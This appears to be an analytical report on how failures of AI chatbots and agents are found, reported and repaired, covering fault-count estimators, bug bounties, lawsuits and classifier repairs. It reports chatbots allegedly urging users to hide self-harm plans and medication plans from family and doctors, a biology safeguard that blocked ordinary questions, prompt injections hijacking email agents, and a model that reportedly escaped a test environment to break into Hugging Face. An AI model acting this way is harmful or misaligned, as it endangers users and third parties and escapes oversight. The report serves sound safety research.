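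The formula comes from comparing how many faults should be reported zero, one and two times. If reports of a fault arrive at random with an average of λ, the chances of zero, one or two reports are e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Adding these up over all faults gives the expected values of f0 (the number unseen), f1 and f2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of the expected f1 is at most twice the product of the expected f0 and f2. They are equal only if all the faults are equally likely to draw reports. In reality some are much rarer than others, so the true number of unseen faults may be far above 200.

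Böhme also gives a formula for predicting how many new faults further reports would reveal. In this example, another 200 reports should reveal a little over 70, and the chance that the next report reveals a new fault would then be about 29%. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond this point, where the sample has doubled.

Böhme tested these methods on open-source programs, in fuzzing runs totalling 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on, but they apply only to what the search can reach, which Böhme compares to a net that doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh. Users don't report failures they don't recognise, such as a believable invented date, so the Chao1 estimate of 200 doesn't include those failures.

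### Copied reports, duplicate rules and changing models

Both estimators assume that people report faults independently, but people on the internet often don't. Suppose someone posts 40 of the 90 faults that had been reported once on Reddit, and one reader of each post sends the developer a copy. The developer now has 240 reports, with 50 faults reported once and 60 reported twice. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 45% to 21%, and the Chao1 estimate of unseen faults falls from about 200 to about 21, even though nobody has found a new fault or fixed an old one.

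Duplicate rules have the opposite effect. Most bounties pay only the first person to report a fault, so people who know it has been reported have no reason to report it again. If staff also delete any duplicates they receive, all 120 faults will appear exactly once. Good–Turing then estimates a 100% chance that the next report will be new, and the version of Chao1 for data without repeats estimates more than 7,000 unseen faults. To use these methods, a developer has to keep duplicates and record who sent each one and where they learned of the fault.

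Staff must also decide which reports describe the same fault. Böhme's method requires that the same input always belongs to the same species, but a chatbot may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Two people may describe one failure region in such different words that staff count it twice. The estimates will be too high if staff split faults too finely, and too low if they group different faults together.

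The estimators also assume that the chance of finding each fault stays the same. That chance changes if searchers learn, which is why Böhme and colleagues found that the usual estimates were too low for greybox fuzzers. By contrast, *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that Good–Turing can considerably overstate the risk in software, because it treats pieces of code as independent when they often run together. These estimates are best used as rough guides, mainly to see whether the share of new faults is rising or falling.

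Changing the model disrupts the counts more than anything else, because fixes remove old faults and new training adds others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a failure depends on the particular model. The researchers took small models trained separately on the same text, with different random starting values and the text in a different order, and gave them all the same safety training. They then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of 150 models and compared how often each prompt worked.

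| What differed between two models | Correlation between the jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|
| Only the order of examples in safety training | 0.984 |
| The original training run, on the same text | 0.811 |
| The original training run and the text | 0.779 |

They also compared 91 jailbreak templates, into which an attacker can insert any forbidden request. The best template for a model was still the best in only 27% of comparisons after the model was retrained from scratch, and in 67% after only the safety training was repeated. So reports on an old model are a poor guide to which jailbreak will work best on a new one trained from scratch, even if the training text is the same.

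Old reports still make useful tests. The prompts that most often broke one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run. These models had at most a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The leading commercial models are much larger, so the exact figures may not apply to them. But the safest way to estimate unseen faults is to start a new count with each new model.

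### Falling returns in software bounties

Software bug bounties have run long enough to show how discovery slows. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch, then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme finds about 40% as many flaws in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. Exceptions included Twitter's programme, which found flaws at an almost constant rate, and that of the social network VKontakte, where discoveries peaked months after launch.

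Individuals slowed down much faster. The chance that a participant made a k-th discovery in the same programme fell roughly as 1/k^1.85, so a tenth discovery was about 1.4% as likely as a first. Rewards rose for later discoveries, but not by enough to make up for this, so participants had a financial reason to switch programmes, and they did. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing ones received about one fewer report.

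Programmes with twice as many participants found about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person soon runs out of flaws that their particular skills can find. They recommend that companies focus on recruiting newcomers instead of keeping people who have already done well.

The evidence that individual returns fall is stronger than the evidence that doubling the crowd doubles the finds. Programmes with many flaws may attract more people, which would also link larger crowds to more finds. The slowdown in finds over time could mean that few flaws remain or that people have gone elsewhere. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites earlier work that favours the first explanation, in which testing a large system quickly becomes less productive once the obvious bugs are gone.

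### How often two people find the same flaw

A company has to fix a flaw quickly if a second person is likely to find it soon. Fixing a flaw that nobody else would ever have found achieves little, and publishing the fix may even alert attackers. Several studies have therefore measured rediscovery, in which a second person independently finds the same flaw.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and counted one as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) used 25,358 reports about Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 about Firefox.

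| Study | Flaws in | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, public releases | 8.63% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, development versions | 4.26% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, public releases | 9.27% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, development versions | 12.37% |
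| Ablon and Bogart | Software targeted by a private group, within one year | 5.7% |

The browser figures probably understate how easy the flaws were to find, because nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is fixed. Chromium's developers took 12 days on average to fix flaws in development versions, compared with 81 days for public releases. Firefox's developers took 103 days for development versions, which may partly explain that higher rate.

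Counting duplicates is also difficult. The first version of Herr and colleagues' study relied on Google's labels, but many of the reports labeled as duplicates came from an automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Correcting the data lowered the rates for both Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

Rediscoveries tend to come soon after the original report. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% came within a month. The most famous example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, which went unnoticed for three years until two teams found it within days of each other. Such close timing may occur because people follow the same new idea or use the same new tool. These studies predate the current AI tools for finding flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested 24 configurations of such tools, which found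 265 underlying security faults. If many people run the same tool on the same code, rediscovery will probably become more common.

### What carries over to AI models

The case for recruiting new people probably applies to models at least as strongly as to software. A model can fail in any language and on any subject, so a newcomer who speaks Swahili or knows about infant medicine can try things that a veteran jailbreaker wouldn't. An invitation-only bounty that keeps the same entrants for years is likely to find fewer and fewer failures, and its sponsor may wrongly conclude that the model has become safer. Maillart and colleagues also suggest directing people's attention to major updates, which would include the release of a new model.

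The rediscovery percentages are harder to apply to AI models. Finding a browser flaw takes technical skill, and fewer than 1,300 outsiders reported one in Chromium's public releases in 14 years. Anyone can type a prompt, and more than 2,000 people tried to break chatbots at DEF CON in 2023, so people probably rediscover simple jailbreaks far more often than browser flaws. An elaborate universal jailbreak may be more like the zero-days in RAND's records.

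Models also don't stay in use long enough for a failure to last 6.9 years. Many failures will disappear unreported when the developer retires the model. Others may survive in its successor, and if nobody has reported them by then, the wait for a first report starts again.

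## Whose failures go unreported?

Some failures are reported far more often than others. When GPT-4o began flattering everybody, people complained within days. Other failures affect people who can't recognise them, are too unwell to complain, or got what they wanted. The most detailed examples come from lawsuits, mostly about deaths. Much of what the families allege has not yet been proven, and OpenAI disputes a good deal of it.

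### Advice that sounds right

People who ask a chatbot about medicines are badly placed to spot its mistakes. OpenAI has said more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

The lawsuit in that article concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a day-by-day plan, not approved by any doctor, for her to stop taking her seizure medicine over about 25 days. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that they accuse ChatGPT of in effect practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. When the articles came out in October, the company had not yet responded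 in court.

Wan's neurologist told The New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered taking her off the drug, so he would probably have recognised the plan as dangerous if he had seen it. But the complaint alleges that the chatbot told Wan not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. If that is true, the chatbot's bad advice also kept other people from noticing the plan.

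Ratings wouldn't reliably catch this kind of error either. Someone who already wants to stop taking a medicine may well give a thumbs-up to a plan for doing so. When a medicine causes harm, a doctor or pharmacist may notice and report it even if the patient doesn't, but nobody else sees a private chat unless the user shows it to them.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about ways to end his life, and offered to draft a note to his family. It also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, the chatbot urged him to keep it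 hidden.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's part in Adam's death would have stayed hidden if his family hadn't searched his devices. Adam was in no state to file a report, and by the family's account he had come to regard the chatbot as a friend, which probably made him less likely to report it.

OpenAI's software scanned the conversations throughout. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet OpenAI never stopped a conversation, and its software scored the last photograph Adam sent at 0% for self-harm.

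The complaint also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, figures that Fortune (2025) and other outlets repeated. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the counts show how much of the conversation was about suicide but are weak evidence of how many replies were harmful. The flags have the same limitation, because a system that detects messages about self-harm can identify a person at risk without detecting that the model has just given that person a dangerous answer.

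In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. According to the filing, he had also told it that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

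The filing at least partly blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, because OpenAI's terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called this response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT exactly the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The two sides' figures don't contradict each other, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers on other occasions. It is harder to determine whether those answers caused the death, and the court has to decide that. But if the complaint quotes the replies accurately, some of them were failures by OpenAI's own standards, because the company says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions.

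Outsiders had little chance to check the quotations at first. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive information. In December, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

The misuse argument could also discourage reports. If a company's terms forbid a subject, anyone who reports a dangerous answer on that subject has to admit to breaking the terms. A teenager who worried about losing an account, or about who might read the report, would have good reason not to report the answer. Anonymous reporting might help, but few of the systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed it.

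### Why long conversations hide failures

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The company said that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

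The Raines' lawyers treat this as an admission that OpenAI had been hiding a known flaw. OpenAI says only that it learned of the problem "over time", which leaves open whether it knew before Adam died.

The complaint offers one explanation for how testing could have missed the problem. It cites the document OpenAI published with GPT-5, which suggests that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with separate prompts, each containing one harmful question. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. The two tests used different inputs, so some of the difference may come from harder questions in the second test.

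Long conversations would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model gives a safe reply 99.9% of the time, and each reply is independent of the others. Over 1,000 replies to someone in crisis, the chance that all are safe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Someone who spends hours a day with the chatbot will probably get at least one unsafe reply, while someone who sends a few messages almost certainly won't. The risk to heavy users is higher still if the failure rate also rises as a conversation gets longer. The people most dependent on a chatbot are therefore the most likely to receive a dangerous reply, and they may be the least likely to report it.

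These failures are also hard to report usefully. An engineer who copies the last message into a new chat may see the model respond perfectly, because the earlier messages helped cause the failure. The full record might run to thousands of messages, many of them very private. Paid searchers have little reason to look for such failures, since the large bounties concentrate on biology, cybersecurity and hijacked agents, and those offering them want results that staff can repeat.

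### What OpenAI's usage data show

If people in distress don't report failures, a developer has to look for those failures in its users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives initial estimates of how often users show three kinds of warning sign.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
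| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users that April, so 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week. The estimates describe users' condition, not the model's failures, and most of these people may have received good replies. Some are also counted in more than one row.

The figures are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages that show suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a million messages would include 500 real cases, of which the detector would catch 450. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong, and counting flags would overstate the rate nearly threefold. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people.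 OpenAI describes the same trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. But it gave no overall rate for real traffic, so nobody outside the company can work out how many inadequate replies remained. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these subjects, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail on, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of failures in ordinary use. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations, also chosen for difficulty.

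Even specialists often disagree about what counts as a bad reply. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI, any two of them agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. They still found 52% fewer bad replies from the new model than from GPT-4o for suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer for other mental health problems. Someone in the middle of a crisis can hardly be expected to judge whether a reply is bad.

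### Warning signs spread across several chats

A person may mention suicidal thoughts in one chat and make an ordinary-looking request in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes an attempt to deal with this. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

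In OpenAI's own tests, the May updates improved the rate of safe replies in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to other people. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain. Rises from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first leaves a failure rate of 40% and the second a rate of 10%.

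Another lawsuit involves the kind of request the summaries are meant for. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI announced the change. According to his family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he asked ChatGPT about ending his life on 30 March. On the night he died, 23 days later, it allegedly helped him schedule a social media post for after his death. Scheduling a post is an ordinary task, so the request would have been alarming only in light of what he had said earlier.

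This case also suggests that dangerous failures may not require months of heavy use. The family says Mathias had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, for homework and hobbies, and that the conversations changed in January 2026 after he began asking about Stoic philosophy. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Those words are harmless by themselves, so a search for dangerous vocabulary would have missed them.

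### When the person harmed isn't the user

A user who is planning to hurt someone has little reason to report a chatbot that helps. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praise a model for answering an improper request, so a developer that relied on ratings might count the failure as a success. The intended victim can't report the failure because they never see the conversation.

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists several lawsuits of this kind against OpenAI. One follows an August 2025 murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, in which a man killed his mother. In another, the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT failed to connect the signs of what the accused gunman was planning. In a third, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the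 case for lack of evidence, so this claim needs particular caution.

OpenAI noticed a warning sign before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, including two at home, before killing herself. According to one of the lawsuits covered in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but didn't alert the police. She opened a second one, which OpenAI says it didn't discover until after the shooting.

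The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered her a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI says this is false and that the executive the plaintiffs name took no part in the original decision.

Whichever version of events is right, the developer knew about the first account and the people in danger didn't. More user reports would not have solved that, because the developer had not passed the warning on. It had to decide how much evidence justified sharing a private conversation. Under the policy OpenAI described in August 2025, its reviewers could contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but the company did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

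The courts may still require more. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in November 2026 that it shouldn't have to meet the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. A therapist knows the patient and sees relatively few people, whereas OpenAI would have to pick out credible threats from hundreds of millions of users, many of them writing fiction or joking. But OpenAI can use software to search all of those conversations, which no therapist could do.

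Closing an account stops a conversation, but if the person can open another account, the developer may lose track of someone it had already identified.

### Agents with nobody watching

When an agent works alone, there may be no reply for anyone to rate. A user might have an agent sort a thousand emails overnight, then check in the morning only that the inbox looks tidy. If a prompt injection in one email made the agent forward a client's documents to a stranger, the user would still see a finished task. The client, who never agreed to use the agent, might not learn of the leak for months and would have no obvious way to trace it to the agent.

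In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, hidden attacks of this kind succeeded far more often than attacks typed into the chat, so the most successful attacks were the ones users are least likely to see.

Some agents have no user to report their failures. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so no customer could have complained about it. The developer has to catch failures like this through its own monitoring, or the victim has to notice an intrusion. A victim who notices one may struggle to tell whether a person or a model was responsible, because server records may show only where the connection came from.

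### Language and distance

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had begun adapting its crisis resources to local needs in the United States and Europe, and that it planned to expand to other markets. At that time, ChatGPT referred people in the US to the 988 crisis line and people in the UK to Samaritans, and gave people elsewhere a link to an international directory of helplines.

Families outside these regions may also find it harder to report what went wrong. The local news site Focal News reports in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that Mathias Habib's family spent three months without information while the Lebanese security forces examined his devices. His father eventually found lawyers in the United States. Focal News describes the family as the first plaintiffs from the Middle East among 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco.

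That doesn't mean such failures are rarer in the Middle East. To sue, a family there has to obtain the chats, suspect that the chatbot played a part, and find a lawyer on another continent. If each step succeeds half the time, seven cases in eight would never reach a court.

Research on user feedback has a similar gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' hand count of complaints and Potts and Sudhof's study of invisible failures both covered only English conversations, so their figures may not hold for people who write in Arabic or Swahili. They might object less often, or in ways that software trained mostly on English doesn't detect. If few complaints are detected in a language, a developer could easily mistake that for good performance.

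The people who search deliberately for failures are a narrow group too. Nearly all the early jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed were men. A lawyer's success on Gray Swan's platform suggests that people well outside computing have useful skills, but they can't be found through contests they don't enter.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can reveal failures that have not been found any other way. They can bring out private conversations and internal decisions, and each side has a strong reason to challenge the other's account. But they are slow and usually begin only after a serious injury.

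| Case | Who might have raised the alarm | Why they didn't | Time from the death to the first lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | His family | They didn't know about the conversations, and ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to hide his plans | About four and a half months |
| Bowen Wan | Her doctors | ChatGPT allegedly told her not to mention the plan | About eight and a half months |
| Mathias Habib | His family | They say nobody told them that he had asked about ending his life | Just under six months |
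| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI | It closed the account without alerting the police, for disputed reasons | About two months |

By the time a case reaches court, the developer may have replaced the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died and more than eight months before her parents sued. A lawsuit can't then get that model fixed, but it may help settle who was responsible and can show what to test for in the next one.

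The number of lawsuits does not reliably show the number of failures. People who received dangerous advice and ignored it have little reason to sue, while publicity about one case can lead other families to look through old chats. Lawsuits can also share a source. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers had helped to bring. Counting these as eight independent discoveries would be a mistake, like counting copied bug reports separately.

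The San Francisco court will also have to consider whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The answer could affect how hard developers look for silent failures. If families have to prove carelessness, a company's records of the failures it found could become evidence against it, so it may be tempted to look less closely. Under strict liability for a defective design, families generally don't have to prove carelessness, so a company would gain less from not knowing about its failures.

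### Reaching people who don't report

A simpler report button would help people who know that something has gone wrong and want to complain. It would do little for Wan, who apparently trusted the advice, or for someone in a crisis, so other people have to notice those failures.

One option is to involve someone the user trusts. In August 2025 OpenAI promised parental controls and said it was exploring ways for users to name an emergency contact, whom ChatGPT could message in severe cases if the user opted in. Mathias Habib's mother told LBCI that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her. An alert might also reveal the model's failures, because a parent who learns that a child is in danger may ask to see the conversation and find replies the child would never have reported.

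But detectors make mistakes, and a false alarm might expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent who reacts badly. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also move to a chatbot that doesn't send them, where nobody would be looking for their distress or the model's failures. Letting users choose who receives the alerts would reduce the first risk, though the most isolated users may have nobody to choose.

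Searches of live traffic, such as those Anthropic runs with Clio, can find failures that nobody has reported. They work best when reviewers judge the model's replies as well as the user's state. A system that flags every message about suicide will produce a long list of people at risk, but staff will still have to find the conversations in which the chatbot made things worse. That requires specialists, as would checking a chatbot's plan for stopping epilepsy medicine, and they can read only a small sample.

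Developers could also pay for reports of harms that their bounties leave out, as Twitter's 2021 contest did for evidence of bias in its image cropping. A similar contest could invite nurses, teachers, crisis counsellors and speakers of neglected languages to test chatbots on subjects they know. Entrants could use invented patients and long scripted conversations, so nobody would have to share a real person's chats. Such a contest would work particularly well for medical errors, because a pharmacist can recognise a dangerous dose without having been harmed by it. It would work less well for emotional dependence, which develops over months and is hard for a healthy volunteer to imitate.

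Bereaved families need a different kind of help. The Raines found the conversations by searching their son's devices, but another family might face a locked phone or deleted chats. A developer could let relatives request a review of the conversations, with an outside clinician present and rules to protect what the dead person would have wanted kept private. The family would get an answer without suing, and the developer would learn of a failure that its user could no longer report.

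## How do findings change the model and its tests?

Once a report reaches someone who can act on it, the developer has to work out how far the failure extends, fix it without breaking anything else, and make sure it doesn't come back. The hypothetical report from the children's nurse shows how this might work. In that example, Model A gave ten times the right dose of infant paracetamol in 7% of its Portuguese replies and none of its English ones.

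### From one report to a lasting test

Staff first rerun the nurse's questions on the current model. The failure rate may well be below 7% even if nothing has changed, because people tend to report failures after an unusually bad run.

Next they write variants to find out how far the failure extends, changing one thing at a time, such as the medicine, the child's age or the language. Suppose questions in Spanish and German also fail, but Portuguese questions with whole-number doses never do. The cause may then be the decimal comma, which these languages use where English uses a point. A model that drops the comma turns 2,5 ml into 25 ml. In that case, a fix that covered only paracetamol in Portuguese would have missed most of the failures.

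Software can do some of this work for jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes a program that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, then inserts ten other harmful requests, each of a different type. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the program counts the prompt as a universal jailbreak. This test shows how many subjects the jailbreak works on, but not how much someone can reword it before it stops working.

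Staff then choose a repair and check it for side effects. A model that refused to discuss children's medicine would never give a wrong dose, but it would be no help to parents who need to know the right one. The check should therefore include ordinary questions about doses as well as the ones the model got wrong.

Finally, the team adds a test that every later model must pass. A fixed list of questions lets staff compare one model with the next, but the questions may leak into training data, and a model could then pass by memorising them. So the team also needs a way to produce new questions of the same kind.

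### Five kinds of repair

| Repair | Speed | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update changed | Users lose the update's improvements, and the old version may have the same fault |
| Changed instructions | Hours | Every conversation, if the model follows them | Unrelated replies may change too |
| Retrained safety classifier | From 16 hours to several weeks | Requests and answers that the classifier can recognise | Overblocking and extra computing |
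| Further training of the model | Often weeks or months | Potentially the whole failure region | Expense, and the risk of new faults |
| Account action | Minutes, once staff decide | One person or network | The model still has the fault, and the person may open another account |

For the nurse's finding, a developer might instruct the model that same day to write doses in words, and later train it to handle decimal commas correctly. A classifier would be a poor choice because the question is legitimate and the wrong answer looks like a right one.

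Classifiers suit jailbreaks better than retraining does, because a developer can replace a separate classifier much sooner than it can retrain a model. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its built-in safeguards often lag months behind the latest jailbreaks, according to *JailbreaksOverTime*. The classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2026 add 3.5% to computing costs, down from 23.7% for the version it tested a year earlier, and refuse 0.05% of real queries.

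Developers can update a model and its safeguards together. After its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. It also keeps training new versions against this attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail", according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by ITPro. Other jailbreaks may have no quick fix, which Anthropic lists among the reasons for raising a severity rating. Its example is a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability of the model.

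Developers also need to fix safeguards that block harmless requests. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months after the launch, describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many more now get through.

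### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a developer can learn from a few successful attacks. They argued that no defence had yet stopped every jailbreak, and that some of the best had been publicly broken within hours. Developers might therefore do better to watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind quickly.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three models, each protected by a classifier that read incoming requests. For each strategy, they gave the defence one or more successful examples and tested it on two sets of new attacks. One set used the same strategy for different harmful requests. The other used a variant of the strategy that the defence had never seen, to imitate an attacker who changes a jailbreak after the developer blocks it.

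All five defences used a technique the researchers call jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model read an example attack, summarised its strategy and wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks for other harmful requests. The best defence retrained a classifier on these attacks and an equal number of harmless messages. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for those strategies and by 93.6% for unseen variants.

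The best defence stopped nearly all attacks in both sets, but the share that still worked was about 16 times higher for variants than for familiar strategies. Another defence, which used less computing power and filtered requests by patterns of text, also did well on familiar strategies, but its performance dropped much more on variants. When the best defence lacked the additional examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across the two sets, compared with 1.3% when it had all of them.

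Every defence refused more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues describe the increase as minimal for the best defence, but it would probably be larger in real use. They measured refusals on WildChat, which also supplied harmless messages for training, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. They also filtered out inappropriate messages, which would have removed many of the borderline requests that a classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

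Rapid response also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Even if it can, a fix comes too late when a single answer is enough to cause serious harm. The approach suits misuse that takes many conversations, because the developer can intervene partway through.

### A repair that blocks 99% of the reported prompts

Suppose a developer collects 200 working prompts for one jailbreak and retrains its classifier on them. The classifier now blocks 198 of those prompts, or 99%, but only 120 of 200 new variants written by another team, or 60%. The 99% figure overstates the repair because the classifier has mostly learned to recognise the wording of the reported prompts.

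The 60% block rate better reflects what an attacker will experience, because someone whose prompt stops working will change it. If each new variant has an independent 40% chance of getting through, the attacker needs 2.5 attempts on average and has a 92% chance of succeeding within five. If the classifier blocked 99% of new variants, the attacker would need 100 attempts on average and have about a 5% chance of succeeding within five.

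A developer has to plan this second test before starting the repair. It should keep the test variants away from the engineers. People or a model that didn't produce the training examples should write these variants, because otherwise both sets may leave out the same things. The developer should also hold out whole types of variant, as Peng and colleagues did, because setting aside a random fifth of all the variants would leave near-copies in both sets.

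A variant tests the repair only if it worked on the unrepaired system. Suppose the old system already refused 80 of 200 fresh variants, and 80 others still get through after the repair. The repair has then stopped 40 of the 120 that used to work, or 33%. The test also needs harmless requests that resemble the attacks, because otherwise a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

The margin of error on the 60% is about 7 percentage points either way with 200 independent variants, and about 14 with 50. If engineers use the 80 variants that got through to improve the classifier, they need new variants to measure the improvement.

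### Repair times in a live product

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report unusually detailed repair times for a small safety classifier sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so the figures are a company's account of its own product.

A round starts when staff confirm that the classifier has missed something and gather at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write roughly 4,000 training examples in five hours, half harmful and half harmless. Checking and selecting the examples takes three hours and retraining takes six, for a total of about 16 hours. Some rounds need a further stage of training, which brings the total to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours. These times don't include the wait before anyone notices the failure, which may be much longer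 than the repair.

Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 cases this way. The exception was an attack in a language with little training material, which the models that write the examples handle poorly. Staff took over after two failed rounds. Speakers of such languages may therefore wait longest for a repair, and the failures they encounter are also the least likely to be reported.

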